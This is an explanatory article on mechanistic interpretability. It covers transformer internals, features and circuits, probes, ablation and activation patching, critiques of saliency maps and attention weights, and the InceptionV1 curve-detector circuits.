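# Mechanistic interpretability: how the study of neural networks' inner workings moved from speculation to tested circuits

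## What a circuit is and what would show that a network uses it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it turns an input into an output. This is needed because developers write a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal settings over many examples, but nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network completes a sentence or recognises a dog. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the trained parameters as implementing algorithms. They compare the researcher's job to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software, which involves taking it apart, proposing what each part does, and then testing the proposal. Researchers have argued about the testing step for much of the field's history.

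### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The units that produce these numbers are called neurons, and a neuron's output on a given input is its activation. To compute an activation, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 3 and 1, weights 2 and −4 and no constant, a ReLU neuron has an activation of 2. If the inputs are swapped, the sum is −10 and the activation is 0.

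Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Researchers can read all of these numbers exactly, repeat a run as often as they like and overwrite any value halfway through, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding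 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still use this description. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does the following:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The final stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added, which is why researchers can ask how much each component contributed to a result.

Several attention heads work in parallel to produce the attention output, and each head moves information between tokens. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for that token and each earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight each token gets. The head then uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, transforms the average and adds the result to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head attends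 to is determined separately from what it copies from them.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token position separately. It passes the stream through a hidden layer, which typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and adds the result back to the stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses subject-verb agreement as an example. After "The manager", the logit for "is" should be higher than the logit for "are", and after "The managers" it should be lower. Researchers can subtract one logit from the other to get the logit difference, a single number they can track while they change things inside the model.

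### Features and circuits

Individual weights are hard to interpret, so researchers look for larger units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the basic unit is the feature and that features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. In a layer of two neurons with activations a1 and a2, the strength of the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6·a1 + 0.8·a2. The simplest case is a single neuron. For example, the direction (1, 0) is the first neuron alone.

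A single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single property. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by using the same neurons for several features.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, require that a feature cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the word for any subspace of the network's representations and treat what that subspace means as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and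 to affect behaviour connected with it. Under their definition, a researcher who reports a "truth feature" is already claiming that it influences the output, whereas under Joshi and colleagues' definition the researcher is claiming almost nothing. In all three definitions, a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as a neuron or a direction.

A circuit is a subgraph of a network, meaning a set of components and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Olah and colleagues took features as the components and the weights between them as the connections. In work on transformers, the components may also be whole attention heads or MLP layers. Any network contains an enormous number of subgraphs, so picking one out does not show that it carries out the behaviour.

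### Correlation, cause and mechanism

The weakest claim about a component is that its activity correlates with some property. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the component's activations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. Even if a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, that layer may not produce the refusal, since earlier layers may encode something else that drives both the activations and the answer.

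A causal claim about a component is that changing it changes the output. Researchers test this by ablation or activation patching. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the network as a set of equations and each edit as a change to one of them. The rest of the calculation then runs as before. Nothing inside the network is random, so the same input and edit always give the same output.

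That makes effects easy to measure, but their meaning depends on the replacement value. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no real input produces, so a model given that value may fail because the state is unusual. Even a clean result supports only a limited conclusion. In the refusal example, it shows that an edit at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but Joshi and colleagues deny that it identifies the refusal mechanism.

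A mechanistic claim is that the components together carry out a stated algorithm. The glossary of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as a symbolic algorithm that people can understand and that explains the model's computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain that ablation alone is not enough because the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does. They ask researchers to state the supposed operation first and derive predictions from it, including which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. They also distinguish each component's role from how the roles depend on one another.

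A stated algorithm also implies what would happen under edits that nobody has tried. Mueller points out that such edits are easy to test in a neural network because researchers control every value. Researchers still cannot test every possible edit.

The label "mechanistic" doesn't reliably indicate which claim a study supports. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic if it examines the model's internals and establishes causes by intervening on them. A study can meet both conditions and still support only a causal claim. Barez and colleagues also say that changing a behaviour is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it.

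### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network receives two positive numbers, x1 and x2, which are always equal in the data. It has two hidden units, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and its output is y = 2·h1. When both inputs are 3, both hidden units are 3 and the output is 6.

A probe on h2 predicts the output correctly on every example by doubling h2. Yet setting h2 to zero leaves the output at 6, while setting h1 to zero reduces it to 0. The probe succeeded because x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. On an input with x1 = 3 and x2 = 5, the probe would predict 10, but the network would still output 6. In a network this small, one could check the weight from h2 to the output and see that it is zero. Checking weights this way seldom works in a large network, because the number of paths from a neuron to a later one grows exponentially with the number of layers between them.

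Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version of this gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They instructed the model to answer wrongly when judging factual statements true or false, and used an existing probe to read truth from its activations. They then split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of items from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, then by how much small changes in them affected the model's answer. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

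Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe ranked high flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading almost five times as far as removing the shared ones did. The contrast is weaker than in the toy network, since probe-only features still had more effect than random ones. The gap between shared and probe-only features also shrank, to 12.2 against 8.5 percent, when the team picked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

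So far, ablation has corrected the probe, but it can also mislead. If the output is y = max(h1, h2), the larger of the two units, then an input of 3 gives an output of 3, which doesn't change when either unit is set to zero. Someone who ablates one unit at a time would rule out both, although both carry the signal and removing them together brings the output to 0. Mueller compares this to a stock example from philosophy, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so it would still have broken if only one child had thrown.

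Ablating the units together corrects the causal claim but doesn't show how the network uses them. The last column below adds a network that passes h1 on and uses h2 only when h1 is zero.

| Edit, on an input of 3 | y = 2·h1 | y = max(h1, h2) | y = h1, or h2 if h1 is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| h1 set to 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 set to 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 copied from a run on 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

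The two networks on the right carry out different algorithms but give identical results under every ablation, single or joint. Copying a larger value into h2 distinguishes them.

Researchers can find some of the missed causes by restoring components instead of removing them. For such cases, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends starting from a run in which the signal is absent and restoring one component at a time. In the max network, restoring either unit brings the output back. Restoring one unit fails when the output needs both at once, as with y = min(h1, h2), but plain ablation works there. Testing every combination would catch both cases, but it is infeasible because 100 components have about 10^30 subsets.

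It is less clear how often real models contain such redundancy. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model, and that the effects of parallel components usually add up, so removing one has a visible effect. Backup components, which take over when another fails, were already known. Hu and colleagues note that later parts of a model can make up some of the loss after an ablation, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore combines the removed component's contribution with the rest of the model's response. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) then searched language models in both directions and counted a connection as part of an either-or arrangement if it appeared only when they restored signals. These arrangements typically linked backup paths for the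 same function. If the two searches are not equally sensitive, the method misclassifies some additive connections.

Redundancy also affects the standard test of a whole circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's output. In the max network, a circuit that contains only h1 passes perfectly on the data, and so does one that contains only h2, so each is sufficient for the behaviour but neither is necessary. Chen and colleagues show that a search for the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one branch of every such arrangement. Barez and colleagues report that circuits in practice are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that they typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour.

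We should therefore ask whether each method's experiments, from the neuron pictures of the 2010s onwards, supported a claim about correlation, cause or mechanism.

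## Reading neurons, probes and attention maps, 2013 to 2020

Before researchers looked for circuits, they mostly studied what made a single neuron active or what information a layer's activations contained. They could do both without changing anything inside the network, so much of what they found was correlational. From 2018, several groups tested whether networks used what these methods had found, and some popular methods did badly.

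### What makes a neuron active

Researchers began with image networks. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. Researchers can display a first-layer filter as a patch of coloured pixels, but they can't display later filters this way because those take feature maps as input.

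In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) ran a network's calculation backwards to see which patterns in an image activated its feature maps. They fed photographs to an eight-layer network, chose one activation, set the others in its layer to zero and passed the result back through reversed layers to the pixels. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each feature map they examined. The second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures, the fourth to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. One fifth-layer map responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common. The reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in their backgrounds.

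They also slid a grey square across some photographs. When it covered a dog's face, the activity of the strongest feature map fell, and so did the probability of the label "pomeranian". This intervention changed only the image, so it shows that the face affects both the feature map and the answer, but not that the answer depends on the feature map. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to human faces, while the answer depended on the dog.

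Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, did something similar for text. They trained recurrent networks, which read one character at a time and carry a memory forward, on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code. They then coloured each character by the value of a single memory cell. One cell started high on each line and decayed until the line break, as a length counter would. Others switched on inside quotation marks or brackets. During training, error signals travelled back at most 100 characters, yet one cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230. The best networks also beat a model limited to the previous 20 characters, particularly on characters that depend on distant text, so they did use distant text. But the researchers identified the cells only by looking at their values, and didn't test whether changing a cell would stop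 the network from closing a quotation.

Searching a dataset for strong activations has a weakness. If every dog in the photographs stands on grass, the search cannot distinguish a dog neuron from a grass neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, instead created images to order. They started from random noise x, computed how the neuron's activation a would change with each pixel, and moved every pixel a small step in the direction that raised it:

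new x = x + step size × ∂a/∂x

Repeating this many times produces an image that excites the neuron strongly. Without further constraints, the image is mostly high-frequency noise that never occurs in photographs. Researchers therefore penalise fine-grained patterns, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step to favour patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes. They can also restrict the search to images from a generative model. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it unclear which parts of the image come from the neuron and which from the generative model.

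A single optimised image can also mislead. For one neuron, it showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the team optimised several images at once to excite the neuron while differing from one another, some had no eyes, but all had fur. The neuron also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. Optimisation gives causal evidence about which images excite a neuron, but not about how the neuron's activation affects the output.

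Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how unreliable dataset examples can be for interpreting neurons in language models. They collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with dates, and those from novels had people handling documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have reached a clear but wrong interpretation.

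Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions in activation space, and 14 percent of the randomly drawn sets. A pattern in a neuron's top examples was therefore weak evidence that the neuron itself was meaningful, though the sample was small, at 25 neurons and 33 random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together and that each dataset occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The problem seems milder in image networks, where Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

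### Whether selective neurons matter

A neuron may have a stable meaning and still contribute little to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with an index of class selectivity:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit that averages 8 on pictures of cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.6 for selectivity, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. The team set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose. In a network that classified handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation,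 and later layers showed no relationship.

Morcos and colleagues therefore warned that studying highly selective units, or searching for the inputs that activate them most, may be misleading. However, they measured only selectivity for classes. A unit that detects curved edges and responds about equally to pictures of every class would score close to 0 on their index, and they acknowledged that their results might not extend to units selective for such features.

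Removing one unit at a time also misses redundancy, as in the network that outputs the larger of two hidden units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes follow-ups with conflicting results. One confirmed the finding for single units, but removing many units together suggested that selectivity helps. Another, by Ukita, found that removing units tuned to edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing less tuned ones. Removing units from a trained network also can't show whether it needed selective units to learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalising selectivity during training. In a follow-up, they found that less selective networks were more robust to naturally corrupted images.

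### What a probe's accuracy shows

Other researchers looked for information spread across a whole layer. To train a linear probe for parts of speech, they run sentences through a network and record the activation vector h for each word, along with a label such as "noun" from a human annotator. They then fit a matrix A and a vector b so that

softmax(A·h + b)

gives the right label a high probability, where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Only A and b change, while the network stays fixed. If the probe does well on new sentences, a linear function can recover the labels from the activations. But the credit may belong to the probe, which could have memorised that "dog" is a noun, and even information that is really there may play no part in the network's output.

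Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. This measure is unrelated to the selectivity of neurons.

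On ELMo, a language model, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 percent on real tags but 92.8 percent on random ones, so its high accuracy was very weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Selectivity and accuracy also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second, 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. The first layer may have had higher accuracy because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

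Control tasks assume that a representation cannot encode random labels, so any success at predicting them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this assumption. Its probing method, which prompts the model instead of adding a classifier, reached 74.5 percent on random tags. This made it the least selective method tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, though other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, so a probe scores worse if it needs more training data or a more complex classifier to reach the same accuracy.

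Neither measure shows whether the network uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, deleted the directions that the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they let BERT predict words from the altered activations. Because any deletion may do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was 94 percent before any deletion:

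| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy without the property (%) | BERT's accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (grammatical role) | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
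| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe detected phrase boundaries easily, yet removing the information about them did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict the damage from removal. For dependency labels, the drop from 94 to 7 is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random deletion was almost as destructive.

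In that experiment BERT could see the word it was predicting. Elazar and colleagues repeated it with the word hidden, as in BERT's training, and some results changed. Removing information about dependency labels lowered accuracy from about 57 percent to 4.7 percent, but so did removing random directions, so by their own rule the result is no evidence that BERT uses the labels. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries after all.

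Deleting a property can also remove others correlated with it. To check for this, the team added the deleted labels back and retrained the word-prediction step on the first set of activations. Accuracy recovered to at least 92 percent for every property except dependency labels, where it reached 74 percent.

### Saliency maps and attention weights

Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an input led to a particular answer. The simplest method computes the gradient of the answer's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a small change in that pixel would change the score. Guided Backpropagation, a variant, discards negative gradients as it goes back through each ReLU and produces much sharper pictures.

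Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A saliency map that explains what the network learned should change as the learning is erased. Plain gradients passed this test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and from Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods, stayed the same throughout. Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost.

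The team also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. This also matters for the earlier neuron pictures, because Guided Backpropagation builds on Zeiler and Fergus's method. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and others, which found that under certain conditions both methods partly reconstruct the input regardless of the network's weights. The grey-square test is better evidence for Zeiler and Fergus's interpretations because it doesn't rely on the reconstructions.

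*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. If a photograph has one central object, any reasonable map will highlight it. The study therefore trained networks on images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, to name one or the other. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those for a random network. So the original test doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation is useless, but it does show that a convincing map of an ordinary photograph is weak evidence about the network.

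Attention weights seemed to offer a more direct explanation, because the network itself computes them. In the text classifiers of the time, a recurrent network produced a vector for each word, and an attention layer averaged these vectors with weights that added up to 1. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap of the words responsible for the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared these weights with two other measures of importance: gradients, and the change in output when they deleted a word. On film reviews the rank correlations were about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In simpler networks that did not mix information between words before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. They suspect that mixing lowers the correlation, since the vector at one word's position may contain information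 from the whole review. They also searched for different weights that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative review they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights separately for each text and ignored the part of the network that computes them. Nobody had shown that a trained network would produce such weights. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word equal weight, the score on one news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, which helps explain why other weights did no harm there.

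Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked on all four datasets they kept, though the weights differed less drastically than Jain and Wallace's. They also used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that saw every word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On medical records about anaemia, however, the original and alternative weights did equally well. The original weights therefore usually carry information about which words are useful for the task, but this doesn't show how much each word influenced the original network. Wiegreffe and Pinter cautioned against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

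Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested influence more directly by changing attention weights in trained classifiers. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but only roughly, and rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better than the weights did.

### The controls that later researchers kept

Barez and colleagues describe the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of information present in activations. Later researchers added interventions inside the network, which became the basis of activation patching and most circuit studies. They also kept the random baselines, for example by training sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights to see whether the features still look meaningful. Researchers have been slower to learn that ablating a single direction does not test whether a network needs a property, and *Refit the Probe*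 still had to argue this in 2026.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcuts that could inflate a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the study also trained probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

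## The first circuits in image models, 2020 and 2021

By 2020 researchers had many pictures of what excites a neuron, and good reasons to distrust some of them. In March of that year, Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, the essay that defined features and circuits and introduced the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The team proposed spending thousands of hours on individual neurons and the weights between them, whereas most interpretability research sought a simple explanation of a whole network.

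### Three speculative claims

Olah and colleagues made three claims and called all of them speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks. The team compared these with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was badly wrong. Olah's team thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also turn out to be wrong.

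"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" had the least evidence for universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It reported curve detectors in four image networks, along with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, but called this evidence anecdotal. A fur detector and a dog-body detector would be active on many of the same photographs, so correlated neurons in two networks may represent different features. A proper test would match features over several layers and check that the weights between them match as well. If universality is false, researchers can still study circuits, but they may have to start again with each important model.

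Olah and colleagues also thought that the field had no shared way to judge its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped users, but both approaches measure whether a method is useful. The team preferred to ask whether a statement about a network is true, as a biologist would about an organism. Because this is hard to establish for a whole network, they proposed making statements about very small subgraphs. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong. However, each statement covers very little of what the network does.

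### Seven arguments about ten neurons

The main example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, which classifies photographs. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Researchers broadly agreed that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain ear or face detectors, and curve detectors fall between the two. These neurons were a favourable case because curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers away from the pixels.

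The team offered seven arguments that the neurons detect curves:

| Argument | What the researchers did | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimised images to excite a neuron | Causal, from image to neuron |
| Dataset examples | Looked at photographs that excite it | Correlational |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves and varied their orientation, curvature and background | Causal, from image to neuron |
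| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs and compared the responses of the whole family | Causal, from image to neuron |
| Implementation | Read the weights leading into the neuron | Structural |
| Use | Read the weights leading out of it | Structural |
| Handwritten circuit | Set new weights by hand to carry out the proposed algorithm | A test of whether the algorithm works |

The dataset examples alone would have been misleading. For one of the ten neurons, many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so it could have been mistaken for a clock detector. To find out what in each photograph mattered, the team multiplied every activation in the previous layer by its weight to the neuron. A neuron's input is a sum of such products, so each product is the exact contribution of one activation, and the team found that the contributions came from curves.

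Drawings let the researchers vary one property at a time. Some simple curves raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Sharp corners had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded them. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron's response faded as the next neuron's increased. But tiny changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation dramatically.

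The team also checked the neuron's weak activations, which made up most of the times it was active. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations almost always went with curves, but when each level of activation was weighted by its strength and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 percent of the total. The team attributed the rest to misfires and to faint curves that the labeller had missed, and visualizations of the contributions revealed faint curves in many of these images. That explanation is plausible, but the hand labels were meant to check the team's interpretation, and the team used its own visualizations to correct the labels.

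The causal evidence in the table is about how images affect neurons. None of the seven arguments involves changing a curve detector's activation and measuring the effect on the network's classification. The outgoing weights show which later neurons receive the detector's signal, including detectors for circles and spirals, but not how much the classification depends on that signal.

### Reading the algorithm and writing it again

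Researchers can learn little from the weights between two neurons until they know what both neurons respond to, so the team labelled each neuron with an image optimised to excite it. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah later compared these images to variable names in a computer program, which are helpful but not decisive evidence of what a variable holds.

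InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so the connection from one feature map to another is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The grid from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation is 5 by 5. Its large positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or near-zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore activates when the early detectors find a piece of curve at each point along that path. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the same path.

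Suppose, using made-up numbers, that early detectors at three points each have an activation of 2 and a weight of 1. The later neuron receives 6 and is active. If the curve bends the other way, the active detectors are the ones with a weight of −1, so the sum is −6, which ReLU turns into 0.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced curve detection back towards the pixels. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explained in the Alignment Newsletter that simple edge filters combine into rough lines, which build cleaner lines and early curves, and these build the final curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights follow the tangent of the larger shape. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but most of it is rotated copies of the same few patterns. Shah estimates that this symmetry leaves about 50 times less to explain.

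The description is incomplete. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the curve detectors also have many smaller incoming weights whose role they did not understand. Some of the grids they displayed merge two successive sets of weights and ignore a ReLU between them.

To test the description, Olah wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights of a blank network. Olah reported in a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that the program rebuilt hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Shah adds that Olah chose the values without looking at the original weights. Cammarata and colleagues then showed both networks the same drawn curves. The handmade neurons approximated the original ones across a range of radii and orientations, but did not handle different colours and textures the way the originals do.

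In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described writing weights by hand as "a very high standard for understanding systems". It is a stricter test than the neuron pictures and probes of the 2010s had passed, because a wrong or vague algorithm would probably not have produced working curve detectors. But the handmade copy shows only that the algorithm can detect drawn curves. Different weights might have produced similar responses, so the claim that InceptionV1 itself uses this algorithm depends on the reading of its weights. The trouble with colour and texture also suggests that the original circuit does something the copy does not.

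The team had more direct evidence of how another circuit affected the network's output. Olah and colleagues described two mirrored pathways for dogs' heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and both feed into later neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The network could instead have learned a cruder detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. In the 2020 talk, Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. Unlike the seven curve arguments, this experiment changed the network internally and measured its output. It supports the claim that the right-facing pathway affects classification, but doesn't test whether the two pathways inhibit each other or how the later neurons combine them.

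### Cats, cars and dogs

The plan to read weights depended on each neuron having one meaning, but some had several. The team's standard example of such a polysemantic neuron responded to both cats and cars. Images optimised to activate it contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggested that it was detecting separate features rather than something cats and cars have in common, such as a shape. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can interpret them one at a time.

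Olah and colleagues proposed superposition to explain why such neurons exist, based on evidence from another part of InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom of its field and windows at the top. Its strongest connections to the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, rather than passing it to another dedicated car detector. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs, the team argued that the mixing was not just a failure to tell them apart. By sharing neurons, the network could save some for more important features.

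As a made-up example of how features could share neurons, suppose one neuron outputs 1 for long-snouted dogs, another outputs 1 for short-snouted dogs, and both output 1 for a car. A later neuron can add the two activations, subtract 1 and apply ReLU. It gives 1 for a car and 0 for either dog, so two neurons carry three features. But if both kinds of dog appear together, the later neuron also gives 1, as if there were a car. The arrangement works only if the features seldom occur together, which is the condition Olah and colleagues set for cars and dogs. They added that larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

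The weights show that car information reaches neurons that also respond to dogs, but not that later layers separate the two again or that the arrangement exists to save neurons. Even so, Olah later called superposition the problem that much of the field's success would depend on.

### How much of the network the team understood

In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. The evidence for most of them was much weaker than for the curve detectors, which the researchers had expected to study for a week but studied for months. Olah also said that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial network.

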